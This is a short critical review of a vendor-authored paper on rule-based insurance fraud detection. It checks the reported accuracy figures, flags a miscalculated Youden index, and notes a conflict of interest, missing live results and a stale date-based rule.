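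On 41,458 test claims, the rules caught 384 of 440 frauds (87.3 per cent) but also flagged 8,836 honest claims, so only about one flagged claim in 24 was a fraud. Fraud was about four times as common among flagged claims as among all claims, so a flag may help investigators choose where to look, but it would be a poor basis for refusing to pay. The paper gives the Youden index (the share of frauds caught plus the share of honest claims passed, minus 1) as 0.69, but its counts give 0.66.

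All the authors work for Rulex, the company that sells the software. They claim that the system improves fraud detection in practice but publish no results from live use. They also do not report how the four expert rules perform alone, so the contribution of the 71 learned rules is unknown.

One of the printed rules flags claims in certain policy classes if the policy began after 16 September 2012. That date may have separated two groups of customers in the training data. Almost every policy in force today began later, so the rule, if the insurer still uses it, now flags nearly every claim in those classes.
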